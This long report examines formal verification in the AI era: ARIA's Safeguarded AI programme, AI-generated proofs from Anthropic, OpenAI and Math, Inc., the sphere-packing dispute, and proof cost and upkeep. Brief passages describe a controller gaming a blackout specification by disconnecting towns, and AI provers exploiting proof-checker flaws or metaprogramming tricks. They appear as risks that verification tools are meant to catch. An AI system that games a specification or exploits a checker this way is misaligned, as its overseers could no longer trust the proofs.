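The theory has to cover systems that take several kinds of mathematics to describe. In a power grid, voltage changes continuously, switches open and close, and demand varies at random. Some risks, such as a drop in wind speed, have a known probability, but nobody can reliably estimate the probability of others, such as a new kind of sabotage. The common language has to express all of these so that engineers can combine models of the weather and the grid with a neural controller.

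The researchers are betting on category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how things combine. Circuit diagrams, Petri nets and computer programs all consist of parts connected according to rules, which category theory can describe in a common way. Ammann compares the most ambitious version of the project to Edgar Codd's 1970 relational model, which led to SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

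ARIA spread the theory work across 22 projects, including some at Oxford, York, Birmingham, Tallinn and Pisa, and two led by independent researchers. Together they are meant to produce a single document, a definition of the new languages about as long as a dissertation. Fifteen research groups with different mathematical tastes may find that harder to write than 15 separate papers. Funding also varies between projects. Sam Staton's project on probability at the University of Oxford received £682,000, more than four times the average if all 22 had shared the £3.5 million call.

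Some of the work is directly relevant to the certificate for the power grid. The danger score V, whose expected value never rises, is a supermartingale. Mirco Giacobbe's project in Birmingham studies supermartingale certificates for temporal logic, a language for requirements that unfold over time, such as "after every fault, power eventually returns." Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who lead two other projects, published a paper in April 2026 on combining stability certificates for the parts of a system. If this works at scale, an operator might certify power stations separately instead of searching for one function that covers the whole grid.

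### A database that checks proofs

Lean and Isabelle store proofs in text files, which suits human authors. Ammann argues that large numbers of AI agents working in parallel need something more like a database. In May 2026 the design was still a list of requirements, but the requirements were specific enough to illustrate with an example.

Suppose the database holds a world model of a power grid, the grid's neural controller, the danger score V and a theorem that bounds the chance of a blackout. An AI agent is trying to make one power station react faster.

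1. The agent works on its own local copy, so it does not have to wait for the network or for other agents.
2. It opens a branch, a separate line of work, and changes the controller there. Because the database stores models and proofs as structured objects instead of text, the agent can look up which results depend on the part it is changing.
3. The old V no longer meets its conditions, so the agent trains a new one. When an attempt fails, the database keeps the grid state that exposed the failure, and the next attempt can learn from it.
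4. The agent submits the new controller together with the new V. The database runs the proof checker and refuses the change unless the proof is valid. It rechecks only what the change affects, not everything it contains.
5. Other agents' copies receive the accepted change later, when they synchronize.

Local copies could cause trouble at the last step. Another agent may meanwhile have lowered the capacity of a power line in the world model and proved that the old controller is still safe. Both changes are valid separately, but the new controller might overload the line at its lower capacity. Ordinary version control compares text and could combine the two edits without detecting a conflict. Ammann wants the database to identify the exact condition that the combination violates. It would have to check for violations at every merge, so the time saved by working separately depends on how often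 agents' changes conflict.

Such a database would guarantee that every stored theorem is true if the proof checker and its axioms are sound. A bug like the one in Lean in July 2026 would be especially damaging, because thousands of agents could build on a false theorem before anyone noticed. The database also would not stop agents from adding competing definitions of the same object, as authors do in the Archive of Formal Proofs.

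ARIA (2025) advertised 27 months of funding for the platform and 30 for the interfaces, with a decision after the first year on whether to continue. In November 2026 ARIA said it was still building and testing the toolkit.

### Who checks the specification

A controller could satisfy a limit on unplanned blackouts by deliberately disconnecting a town whenever demand is high. Ammann wants software that searches for such cases and shows them to the operator before anyone relies on the proof. Other tools would help engineers move between diagrams, ordinary language and formal definitions, and record why they made each choice.

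The specification also involves decisions that engineers have no special right to make, such as how much risk of a blackout is acceptable and whether a hospital should get more protection than a factory. ARIA funded six teams from fields including economics, law and philosophy to work on such questions. Ammann is interested in both public deliberation and mathematical methods for combining people's preferences when information about them is incomplete.

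Another problem is getting one organization to accept another's proof. A regulator needs evidence that a certificate applies to the installed controller, not an earlier version, but the power company may not want to reveal its grid model. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for verifying a claim without seeing the information behind it, are a possible solution, but Ammann writes that adapting them to such large systems will take further research.

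### Twenty million pounds for cybersecurity

A defender who relies on patches has to find and close every route into a computer system, because an attacker needs only one. A proof that covers every possible input would remove the attacker's advantage, so ARIA argues that purely digital security can favour the defender. However, ARIA estimates that purely digital attacks account for only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. The rest involves methods such as phishing, which a proof about code would not stop.

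ARIA opened its £20 million call on May 20, 2026. It planned to give three to six "blue teams" £2.5–3.5 million each to build and verify security software, and to pay one independent red team £2–3 million to attack their work. Projects run in eight-week cycles, with six weeks for building and proving, one for the attack and one for choosing the next target. ARIA expects most blue teams to have two to four people. Over 15 months, a team of that size could put in at most five person-years, a quarter of what the original seL4 verification took. ARIA also expects teams to spend up to £200,000 per cycle on computing, so seven cycles could cost £1.4 million, around half of a typical grant.

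One suggested target is the software that decides which devices can join a private network and which other devices they can reach. A power company might use such a network to let engineers adjust equipment remotely. If an engineer's laptop is stolen, the company revokes its access, and a proof would have to show that no old setting still lets the thief connect. That guarantee would also have to hold as devices are added and as keys and policies change. Another is a secure version of SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers. ARIA also invited proposals to verify proof checkers, because AI systems that search for proofs will also find any flaw that makes a checker accept an invalid proof.

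By mid-October ARIA had chosen eight projects, more than the original call planned for. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The £22 million total averages £2.75 million per project. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* gave October 31 as the next deadline, and in early December ARIA was still accepting proposals and reviewing them every quarter. Later teams will have less time, and if the November 2027 end date holds, a team that starts in March will have nine months, enough for four full cycles.

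ARIA is also funding Metron, a set of tests to measure progress in how well AI reasons about realistic code. Galois is developing it with the Kestrel Institute and Kry10. A team could use Metron to find out whether its AI fails because it reasons poorly or because its tool is awkward to use.

### What the changes of course cost

The cancelled machine-learning contract was worth 31% of the programme's budget. Spending that much over two years on abilities that companies were about to provide anyway would have been a serious waste, and a funder with a less flexible process might have done it. Cancelling it before the deadline also spared applicants the last stage of a competition that would probably have had no winner.

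ARIA had paid for up to 17.5 team-months of proposal writing, but any applicants who had recruited colleagues or turned down other work for the chance to found a new organization could not recover that time. A few months later, the industrial teams lost the chance to enter the competition they had expected next. Strong applicants may be less willing to plan around ARIA's next long competition, particularly if they have to leave secure jobs to enter.

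The cybersecurity call deals with uncertainty more fairly. Applicants know from the start that they will choose new targets every eight weeks, so ARIA can respond to advances in AI without cancelling their projects.

### Who keeps the tools after 2027

The flexibility that helps a research programme is a drawback in infrastructure. A power company that stores its safety proofs in a new database will want to know that somebody will maintain it for as long as its grid controller is in use. Funding for the platform was due to start in June 2025 and run out around September 2027, and funding for the interfaces would run out around the end of that year. Ammann lists maintenance, documentation, standards, governance and finding a community of contributors as unresolved, and a lasting open-source project needs all of these.

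ARIA makes work on the tools open source or permissively licensed by default, so anyone can continue it, but nobody is required to. For the cybersecurity projects, ARIA requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs but lets them keep ownership of the software. If a team has taken no steps towards selling or deploying the software within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may transfer the commercial rights or require the team to release the code. This protects the public if the owner abandons the software, but whoever takes it over would still need money to keep the proofs valid.

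The toolkit may also lack users when the funding ends. Ammann describes the application teams as applying current capabilities, and the red team must be able to work with several proof systems. The cybersecurity projects could therefore succeed with Lean, Dafny or Isabelle and never adopt ARIA's language or database. ARIA excluded proposals that would only build tools. The cancelled industrial competition would have been a natural source of users for the new modelling language.

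ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, helped manage the HACMS programme, which included work on seL4 and the Ivory language. seL4, which had supporters outside HACMS, lasted much better than Ivory. Safeguarded AI's new language could last as poorly as Ivory did unless people outside Safeguarded AI start to depend on it.

According to Ammann, there may be another application call in 2027, but a longer-term home for the tools will take time to arrange. The programme's leadership may also be changing again. ARIA's web page listed Ammann as director in mid-October 2026, but by late November its team list had no director.

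## AI companies as producers of machine-checked proofs

ARIA cancelled its machine-learning competition in 2025, betting that general-purpose AI models would soon have the skills it had planned to pay for. By late 2026, AI companies were producing far more machine-checked proof than the volunteer libraries. Anthropic's proofs about open-source software, announced that October, total 180 million lines, while Mathlib and the Archive of Formal Proofs together have about seven million. It is less clear who will maintain the new proofs, and outsiders have often had to work out exactly what a company proved.

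### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem is the result that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Mathematicians have had a proof since the 1990s, but it relies on a great deal of other mathematics. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London received a five-year grant of about £934,000 for a formalization that could assume anything mathematicians knew in the 1980s, according to *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026).

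Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher who also runs a group at Columbia University, set a team of Claude agents to work on August 7, 2026. Anthropic reports that the agents worked largely on their own and finished on August 17. The result contains 29,511 theorems and about 533,000 smaller lemmas used only in the surrounding proofs. About 2.5 million of its 13 million lines are automatically generated boilerplate. Anthropic acknowledges in its technical report that the code is not yet in a form that could be accepted into Mathlib.

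Buzzard praised this as an extraordinary achievement in autoformalization, the AI translation of ordinary mathematics into machine-checkable form. But according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, and he is still formalizing a more modern proof.

### OpenAI's 722 papers

OpenAI's October 2026 release of 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, was much broader. Most of the results were new, so readers could learn something new from a machine check. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

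Lean has not necessarily checked the main result of a paper that comes with Lean code. Buzzard pointed out on the mathematics blog Xena that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper, so Lean has not confirmed the conjecture itself. OpenAI never said that the code covered everything, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some formalizations were complete.

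The same gap appeared in December, when OpenAI posted six papers claiming to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a statement about four-dimensional spheres. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample in a public build of the code. One counterexample would refute the conjecture, but the papers also claim that there are infinitely many.

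### What Anthropic and Theorem proved about 123 libraries

Anthropic's work with Theorem, a formal verification company, concerns software that people already use. The 123 libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that bombards open-source programs with generated inputs to make them crash. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the team turned these tests into proofs:

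1. Each test is a small program that feeds an input to the library. The team compiled it, together with the library, into instructions for RISC-V processors.
2. Software converted the test into a specification. An ordinary test tries many inputs, whereas the specification covers every input up to 64 megabytes.
3. Claude wrote a proof in Rocq that no such input makes the program crash with a memory error, such as writing past the end of a buffer.
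4. If a real bug made the specification false, the bug had to be patched before Claude could complete the proof.

The size limit and other figures come from OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. A program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the original tests missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

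These guarantees are useful but narrow. They cover only programs that do one thing at a time, on one type of processor, and only the library functions that the test calls. They also don't cover whether the output is correct, so a compression library that returned wrong output without crashing would satisfy the specification. Claude proved a stronger property of the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, by showing that it follows the published standard for the format.

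It is unclear who will maintain the proofs. Because they are about the compiled program, users don't have to trust the compiler, but each proof applies only to one exact sequence of instructions. A new release of the library or the compiler can change that sequence. Few library developers could repair 600,000 lines of Rocq by hand, so someone would have to pay for an AI system to do it or to write a new proof. The specifications may be easier to keep up to date, because they come from the projects' existing tests.

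### The sphere-packing dispute

The sphere-packing problem is to fit equal spheres together as densely as possible. Maryna Viazovska solved it for eight-dimensional space in 2016 and later won a Fields Medal. In early 2024, she and Sidharth Hariharan, then an undergraduate, began formalizing the proof in Lean. They and four other mathematicians wrote a detailed plan and the main definitions, and opened the project to the public in June 2025.

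Several AI companies wanted to try their systems on the Sphere Packing Project. In autumn 2025, a startup called Math, Inc. used its AI system Gauss to fill in 30 missing proofs, contributed some of them, and then stopped writing to the project. On January 30, 2026, its chief executive met Hariharan and asked for help with the 24-dimensional version, because Gauss had already finished the eight-dimensional one. The project's members say that calling them shocked would be a "colossal understatement."

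Gauss expanded the code from 20,000 lines to 80,000 in five days. The original team had expected to need another six months, according to Math, Inc.'s *Completing the formal proof of higher-dimensional sphere packing* (2026). Gauss then formalized the 24-dimensional proof in two weeks, using only the published paper. DARPA helped pay for Gauss's development.

Avigad (2026), in *Mathematicians in the Age of AI*, explains why the team was unhappy. The members wanted a better understanding of Viazovska's result, which nobody had doubted, and a library for later work. They feared that if the company declared the project finished, nobody would get credit for improving the code. Another mathematician, Matthew Ballard, called the episode a "drive-by proving". Avigad is Hariharan's doctoral supervisor, so his account is not neutral, but he acknowledges that the company shared credit in the announcements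 and promised to help clean up the code.

Auguste Poiroux of Math, Inc. said in Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work* that the startup was too small to improve Gauss and work on the project at the same time, so it concentrated on Gauss. It later used the eight-dimensional proof as a test and was surprised when Gauss completed it. "In the excitement, we didn't fully consider the consequences," Poiroux said, adding that the company would be more careful in future. In the company's defence, Hariharan and Viazovska had publicly invited AI firms to take part. But two months of silence made it impossible for the others to plan around Gauss, and part of the work had been meant for a student's undergraduate thesis.

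### Why the team threw the code away

Poiroux and the original team wrote *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (Hariharan, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026), which reports that generating the proof was easier than cutting it from 80,000 lines to 60,000. Some of Gauss's proofs were hundreds of lines long, which made them slow to compile and hard to maintain. Others established trivial facts, such as 4 = 2 + 2, or special cases of theorems already in Mathlib.

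Hariharan (2026) opened a forum thread, *Discussion for Autoformalization*, where other Lean users could ask about the code. Chris Birkbeck, a member of the team, used an AI tool to count the new definitions and got 161. Most had no supporting lemmas, so anyone using them would have to work from first principles each time. One was a less general version of a definition in Mathlib. The number theorist David Loeffler was fairly unconcerned, and rated the quality as "not brilliant (but not terrible either)" in *Formalizing modular forms* (Loeffler, 2026).

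By October the team had discarded the AI-written code because they found it easier to start again, still with plenty of help from AI, than to clean up the existing code.

An experiment with other systems suggests why such code is hard to absorb. Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, replayed the histories of nine human Lean projects. At each point they asked an AI agent to take the next step and compared its edits with the human ones.

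| | Humans | Claude | Gemini | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of modified definitions that contained a marked gap (`sorry`) | 19% | 92% | 80% | 59% |
| Typical size of a modification, in characters | 20 | 150 | 84 | 103 |
| Definitions removed | 4,913 | 408 | 618 | 57 |

People often leave gaps in a proof on purpose while they decide how the argument should go, but the agents took these gaps as requests to fill them. The agents also almost never deleted anything, although deleting is a large part of tidying a library. However, they had only a vague instruction and used models from around the start of 2026. The mathematician Mitchell Taylor, who has formalized several papers with AI, writes that by November the quality of the code had improved dramatically since February.

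### What unused formal code is worth

*How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, an October 2026 essay by Avigad, Buzzard and five other prominent Lean users, generalizes from the sphere-packing dispute. It argues that if everyone already accepts a theorem, a formal proof is valuable only for what people can do with it, such as generalize it or build on its definitions, so code that nobody uses has little value. It also argues that a bad formalization is worse than none, because it can remove the incentive to produce a good one. Avigad and colleagues think the Fermat code will probably have little lasting value either.

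They make a partial exception for new results. In 2026 OpenAI found solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, that become infinite in finite time. Its written proof was mostly incomprehensible, but the Lean version convinced mathematicians that the result was correct.

The seven still want to formalize nearly all of mathematics, and they think most of it could be done within three years. *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026) summarizes their plan. They want people to contribute to Mathlib, fund Tau Ceti and Formal Frontier (a project in which AI agents turn texts into libraries), draft roadmaps for each subject, and set up a nonprofit platform whose tools mathematicians control. They also want contributors to avoid duplicating existing work, review additions in public, and keep their code compatible with every new version of Lean and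 Mathlib. The plan would benefit projects that some of the seven are involved in: Johan Commelin and Oliver Nash help run the Mathlib Initiative, Kim Morrison works for Lean FRO, and these two organizations are behind Tau Ceti.

Others want to go faster, including Asher, who supports a call by Jared Duker Lichtman of Math, Inc. for a project to formalize all known mathematics. Investors are already funding part of this work through the startup Axiom, which raised $200 million in March 2026. In November, Axiom released 16 million lines of Lean covering the Stacks Project, a 7,500-page reference work on algebraic geometry. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* presents the code as a reusable library that links each theorem to the original text. The library's value is better judged by whether outsiders build on it than by its size.

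There is at least one small example of reuse. Reservoir (2026), Lean's package registry, describes a number-theory result that three AI systems formalized in one working day in June. Six days later, the project switched to Tau Ceti for its general tools. AI-written code can evidently be worth importing when its builders designed it for reuse.

### When correctness is the product

The essay's argument is much weaker for software. Nobody seriously doubted Viazovska's theorem, but libexpat contained an undiscovered buffer overflow. A company that uses the patched library is protected from a malicious file even if no other proof uses Claude's lemmas. The proof can be long, repetitive and unpleasant to read, provided the checker accepts it and somebody can produce another when the program changes.

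People do have to read specifications and models. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck is choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. They work for a verification company that sells this expertise, but the 123 libraries support their point. All the proofs rely on a mathematical description of how RISC-V instructions behave. The team presumably used the same description for all of them, so a mistake in it could affect every library.

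In the power-grid example, an AI system could write a new proof of the blackout limit every time engineers adjusted the controller. But the operator would want the definition of a blackout to stay the same, because the regulator has to understand it and neighbouring operators may need to use it too. Avigad and colleagues' advice about general definitions, documentation and public review therefore applies to the specification and the world model, even if the proof is disposable.

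### How to check an AI-written proof

Buzzard's November post on Xena begins with how a theorem is stated. Suppose an AI system writes Fermat's Last Theorem like this: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. Lean accepts this as a meaningful statement, but it is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it, so someone would soon notice the mistake. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. For instance, a safety theorem is true of any controller, however bad, if its assumptions can never all hold at once.

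Reading the statement can be a large job. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not in Mathlib. Axiom has also formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines of Tau Ceti, about 5,600 of which contain definitions that affect the statement's meaning. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked all these definitions carefully. The best evidence that the list is right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem, which would be false if the list left out a group that belongs on it.

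Then the reader has to compile the code, preferably in a sandbox, because AI-written code could in theory delete files. Buzzard tried this with the Fermat proof and quickly ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Readers without such equipment have to trust someone else's report that a proof of this size compiles.

The sphere-packing team's review of Gauss's code shows what else to look for. The team confirmed that Gauss had not altered their definitions and had used only Lean's standard axioms. They also looked for metaprogramming tricks. A trick of this kind exploited the bug in Lean's checker in July. Finally, David Renshaw ran the code through lean4checker, a separate checking tool.

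Much of this work falls on people the AI companies don't employ. The sphere-packing team consisted largely of early-career researchers, including two students, and Renshaw worked for an institute that the US National Science Foundation supports. Buzzard's grant was for formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem, not for auditing Anthropic's version. For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had completed the tests by mid-November, although Buzzard had no reason to expect failures. Google DeepMind also leaves this step to readers. Its *Formal Papers*, a collection of AI-formalized research, warns that people still need to check that the formal statements match the originals.

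### Libraries that merge without human reviewers

If AI writes proofs faster than people can review them, a library can either reject most of the proofs or stop requiring human review. The "merely true" library that Morrison and Commelin proposed would not require human review. Its main protection against abuse would be requiring each account to belong to an identifiable person, laboratory or company. Anyone could rewrite or delete anyone else's work, and contributors who fought over edits would face increasingly long suspensions. The blogger thequantummilkman worries that human moderators would still be needed to decide whether a deletion was justified.

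Tau Ceti has AI reviewers instead. They follow human-written instructions and look for statements that are empty or don't mean what they should, duplicated material, and poor documentation. A program checks hourly for a new version of Mathlib, and AI agents repair whatever the update breaks. The Fermat proof and the 123 libraries still need this kind of upkeep.

The project's rules also deal with conflicts like the sphere-packing dispute. People can register what they intend to work on, and Tau Ceti promises that its roadmaps will exclude research-level topics others have claimed. Student projects take priority, and if a student needs to be the only person formalizing a result, the maintainers will even delete existing material, within reason. The rules bind only Tau Ceti's contributors, so a company working in private could still finish a student's project first.

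### Prove2Me

The Fermat agents worked on Prove2Me, a platform built by Peng and Shuze Chen of Columbia's DAPLab with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha. It divides a large theorem into pieces that many people and AI agents can work on at once:

1. A person called a captain proposes a "mission", usually a result from a paper or textbook.
2. The mission becomes a set of small Lean statements that together lead to the result.
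3. Volunteers connect their own AI agents, which choose statements and try to prove them.
4. The platform records which theorems depend on which, in a single tree that covers all the missions. DAPLab (2026) describes this tree as the key idea, because later missions can use what earlier ones proved.

Participants have completed 101 of the 128 missions on Prove2Me's *Scaling Math Formalization*. One open mission, on the long-run behaviour of Markov processes, has 121 theorems and ten active users. Its captain expects the basic theory to be useful well beyond the mission. Anyone modelling a power grid as a Markov process might use it, for example. The platform is good at dividing up proofs, but each captain chooses their mission's topic, so the missions may not form a well-organized library.

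### Who pays for the shared part

Tau Ceti's contributors pay for the AI they use to write proofs. The project has almost no budget for reviewing submissions and has switched off automatic reviews for now, so people start reviews by hand, sometimes using their own subscriptions. The project hopes that its largest contributors will eventually cover everyone's reviews, either by donating money or by running the reviews on their own models. It would then depend on companies to fund or run the reviews of their own submissions, although people would still write the standards.

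Money that is not tied to one company's proofs would help. On October 15, 2026, nine days after OpenAI's release, the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million partnership to help mathematicians adapt to AI. The partner seems to be OpenAI, judging by the name of the announcement's preview image, but it is unclear how much of the money comes from OpenAI. The total is three times Mathlib's share of the Gerko gift and would pay for 75 person-years at the $200,000 per person-year assumed for earlier projects. But the effort has a much wider purpose than formal libraries, so only part of the money, if any, is likely to go to the people who check and maintain AI-written proofs.

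## Cost, maintenance, incentives and handover compared

The table puts the main cases side by side. An "unknown" means that no reliable figure is available.

| Case | Structure | Cost | Size | Who maintains it | Why people contribute | When the first funding ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | Volunteer community, with paid staff since 2025 | Unknown, apart from a $5 million gift | Over 2 million lines | 28 maintainers, eight of them on the staff of the Mathlib Initiative or Lean FRO | Enjoyment, and wanting their own subject covered | Not applicable, since universities paid most maintainers' salaries |
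| Mizar library | Users' association with a small committee | Unknown | 3.7 million lines | The committee | A journal publication | Unknown |
| Archive of Formal Proofs | Edited like a journal, on a university's servers | Unknown | About 5 million lines | Editors and Isabelle's developers | A citable entry that others keep working | Munich began withdrawing in 2025, and releases continue without an agreed new host |
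| Lean | Company project, then an FRO | About $4 million a year (estimate) | Unknown | 20 employed engineers | Salary | Moved from Microsoft to Lean FRO in 2023 |
| seL4 | Public research body, then a foundation, a university and a company | 20 person-years for the first proof | 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 of proof in 2009 | Proofcraft, UNSW and the foundation | Salary and contracts | CSIRO left in 2021 and UNSW stepped in |
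| CompCert | Public research body and a company | 6 person-years | 100,000 lines of Rocq | Inria and AbsInt | Research and licence income | Has not ended |
| Project Everest | Company laboratory with academic partners | Unknown | 1.3 million lines | Former members and Microsoft engineers | Research and product need | Adopted parts continue, but the handshake proof is unfinished |
| Cedar | Company, now under a foundation | Unknown | 1,600 lines of core model | Presumably Amazon, for the most part | Product need | Has not ended |
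| HACMS | Government programme | $68.2 million budgeted or requested for 2013–2015 | Unknown | No single owner | Contracts | seL4 and AGREE lasted, Ivory did not |
| Safeguarded AI | Government programme | £59 million committed | Tools still under construction | Teams that ARIA pays | Grants and contracts | Ends in late 2027, with no successor chosen |
| Anthropic's proofs for 123 libraries | Company | Unknown | 180 million lines | Unclear | Company research | Too recent to tell |

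### What proof effort depends on

Much of the data on proof effort comes from the seL4 project because its team kept unusually detailed records. *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, brings together three studies.

The team first compared the length of each kernel operation's specification with the length of the C code that implements the operation. The two were close to proportional, with a correlation of 0.95 for the executable specification. A standard industry method, which counts functions described in the user manual, predicted code length poorly.

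In the next study, a linear fit on length accounted for 91% of the variation in person-weeks of effort across six proofs and three specifications. *Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) also reports a linear relationship, both across nine seL4-related projects and for individual engineers.

The last study measured a statement's size by counting the distinct definitions needed to state it, and a proof's size by counting all its lines, including those of the lemmas it relies on. In four parts of the seL4 proof and two entries from the Archive of Formal Proofs, proof length grew with roughly the square of statement size. A likely reason is that a larger system has more data that could break an invariant and more code that could change that data.

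The square rule fits well only after the researchers exclude definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses. They can identify those definitions once a proof is finished, but someone planning a new proof has to guess which ones it won't use.

*Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs* (Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues) tested the rule on all 215 entries in the Archive in April 2015. The rule fitted about 50 entries well, mostly ones on software verification. For about half of the entries, the fit was poor or there was too little data. The constants also varied widely. According to the fitted curves, a statement that rests on 100 definitions takes about 3,100 lines to prove in an entry on a Java-like language and about 24,700 in one on abstract algebra.

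### A worked estimate

Suppose a grid operator wants to verify 30,000 lines of C, comprising the monitor, the backup controller and the code that supports them. The estimate needs five assumptions:

1. The general tools and libraries already exist. The baseline is therefore the 11 person-years that the seL4 team spent on the kernel's own proof, which covered 7,500 lines of C.
2. The specification grows in proportion to the code.
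3. Effort grows with the square of the specification.
4. Control software of a given length is as hard to verify as an operating-system kernel.
5. People write the proofs, at $200,000 per person-year.

The code is four times as long as the verified part of seL4. With effort growing as the square of code length, the proof takes 4² × 11 = 176 person-years and costs $35 million. If effort grew only in proportion to length, it would take 44 person-years and cost $8.8 million.

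Dividing the software helps much more. If engineers can split it into ten independent modules of 3,000 lines, each takes 0.4² × 11 = 1.76 person-years. All ten take 17.6 person-years and cost $3.5 million, not counting the work of proving that the modules behave correctly together. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025) gives this reasoning for building LionsOS, an seL4-based operating system, from small parts with simple specifications. The same paper puts seL4 at about 12 person-years and $350 per line of code. That is almost $250,000 per person-year, so the rate assumed here may be a little low.

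The fourth assumption is the weakest, because the constants vary so much between projects. The estimate is also for a much larger system than the seL4 team had evidence for. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, cites the team's conclusion that verifying and reverifying systems of around 10,000 lines was feasible.

AI has already undermined the fifth assumption. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a teaching operating system whose kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The work took 102 days, including building the proof framework. Even if both researchers worked on it full-time, they spent less than seven person-months, plus the cost of running the agents.

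The result is not directly comparable with seL4's. The xv6 proof covers several processor cores, the start-up code and recovery from power failures, which the seL4 proofs leave out, but it does not show that programs cannot read one another's data. Still, the person-years in the table are now a better guide to the effort verification used to take than to the effort a new project would need.

### Why lines of proof are a poor unit

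Researchers often compare projects by lines of proof per line of code. Gernot Heiser criticizes this in a blog post, *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), using the example of a function that sorts a list. One engineer proves only that the output is in ascending order. Another also proves that it contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times. The code is identical, but the second proof is longer and so looks less efficient, even though its guarantee is more useful.

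Heiser is one of seL4's founders, so he has a reason to dislike a measure that makes it look expensive, but the argument holds for any system. The post also corrects the usual figure for seL4, because people wrote only about 165,000 of the 200,000 lines of proof and software generated the rest. That makes 19 handwritten lines of proof per line of C, compared with about 5 for Ironclad, whose developers relied on an automatic solver and wrote a shorter specification.

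Proof length also depends on the tool and on who is writing. Agents wrote about 190 lines of Rocq for every line of the xv6 kernel's source, although this count includes proofs about user programs and the hardware. They spelled out many steps that a person would have left to an automatic tactic, because this made the proofs faster to check. When agents translated the proofs into Lean, the result was about half as long.

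Small programs vary just as much in how much proof they need. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), one Rust program of 55 lines needed a proof of 1,167 lines, while another of 67 lines needed 336. Anthropic's 180 million lines are therefore not evidence of 90 times as much work or value as Mathlib's two million.

### What upkeep costs

seL4 still has valid proofs after 17 years of changes. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* recalls that in 1979 DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis predicted that constant change in software "sounds the death knell for verification". They thought a sufficiently fanatical researcher might spend two or three years verifying a program if it were certain to stay the same. Their prediction was too gloomy, but they were right that change would be expensive.

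No project in the table allows a clean comparison of building costs and yearly upkeep. The best partial figure comes from seL4, where adding reply capabilities took about a person-year, or 9% of the effort spent on the original kernel proof. If the kernel needed one such change every year, total upkeep would match the effort of that proof after about 11 years. The seL4 proofs have also grown from 200,000 lines to more than 600,000, but much of that growth consists of new guarantees, so it doesn't measure upkeep.

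Lean FRO's estimated budget of $4 million a year covers new features as well as repairs. Most of the cleanup in Mathlib's port to Lean 4 came after all the proofs compiled, so a budget that ended at that point would not have covered it.

Updates to the proof assistant also create repair work. *Lean Pool* reports that three monthly Lean upgrades in a row each broke between 64% and 75% of the archive's projects.

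Good design can make some changes much easier to verify. *Keel* (2026) describes a verified proof checker that runs inside an operating-system kernel and must be updated as another tool adds reasoning rules. Because the checker's C code reads the rules from a table, adding 13 rules required only two one-line edits to the proof about that code, though the developers also had to prove each rule sound. Rechecking everything took 4.7 minutes. Keel's designers knew what kind of change to expect, whereas adding reply capabilities to seL4 disturbed invariants throughout the system.

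### Whether AI lowers upkeep as much as first writing

AI is good at repairs that don't change the design. The xv6 proofs are about the kernel's compiled instructions, which change whenever the source code does, so the proofs need repair after each recompile. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human proof engineers would want to keep doing this, but their agents finished the repairs within several hours each time.

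Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, tested an even milder change. They restructured small Lean programs without altering what the programs did, for example by moving a function's body into a helper function. When they reran the old proofs, only 4% of those supplied with the test set still worked, as did 13% to 27% of those written by three specialized AI models. Yet changing a single name in the proof fixed 109 of the 139 failures where they could try this. A count of broken proofs can therefore greatly overstate the work needed to repair them.

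Repairs succeed less often when they require new reasoning. In *BlueprintRepair* (2026), the best method fixed 109 of 142 failed Lean proof plans. It fixed 81 of the 91 that needed only an edit, but only 18 of the 39 that needed a new proof. With another AI model, no method fixed more than 10 of those 39.

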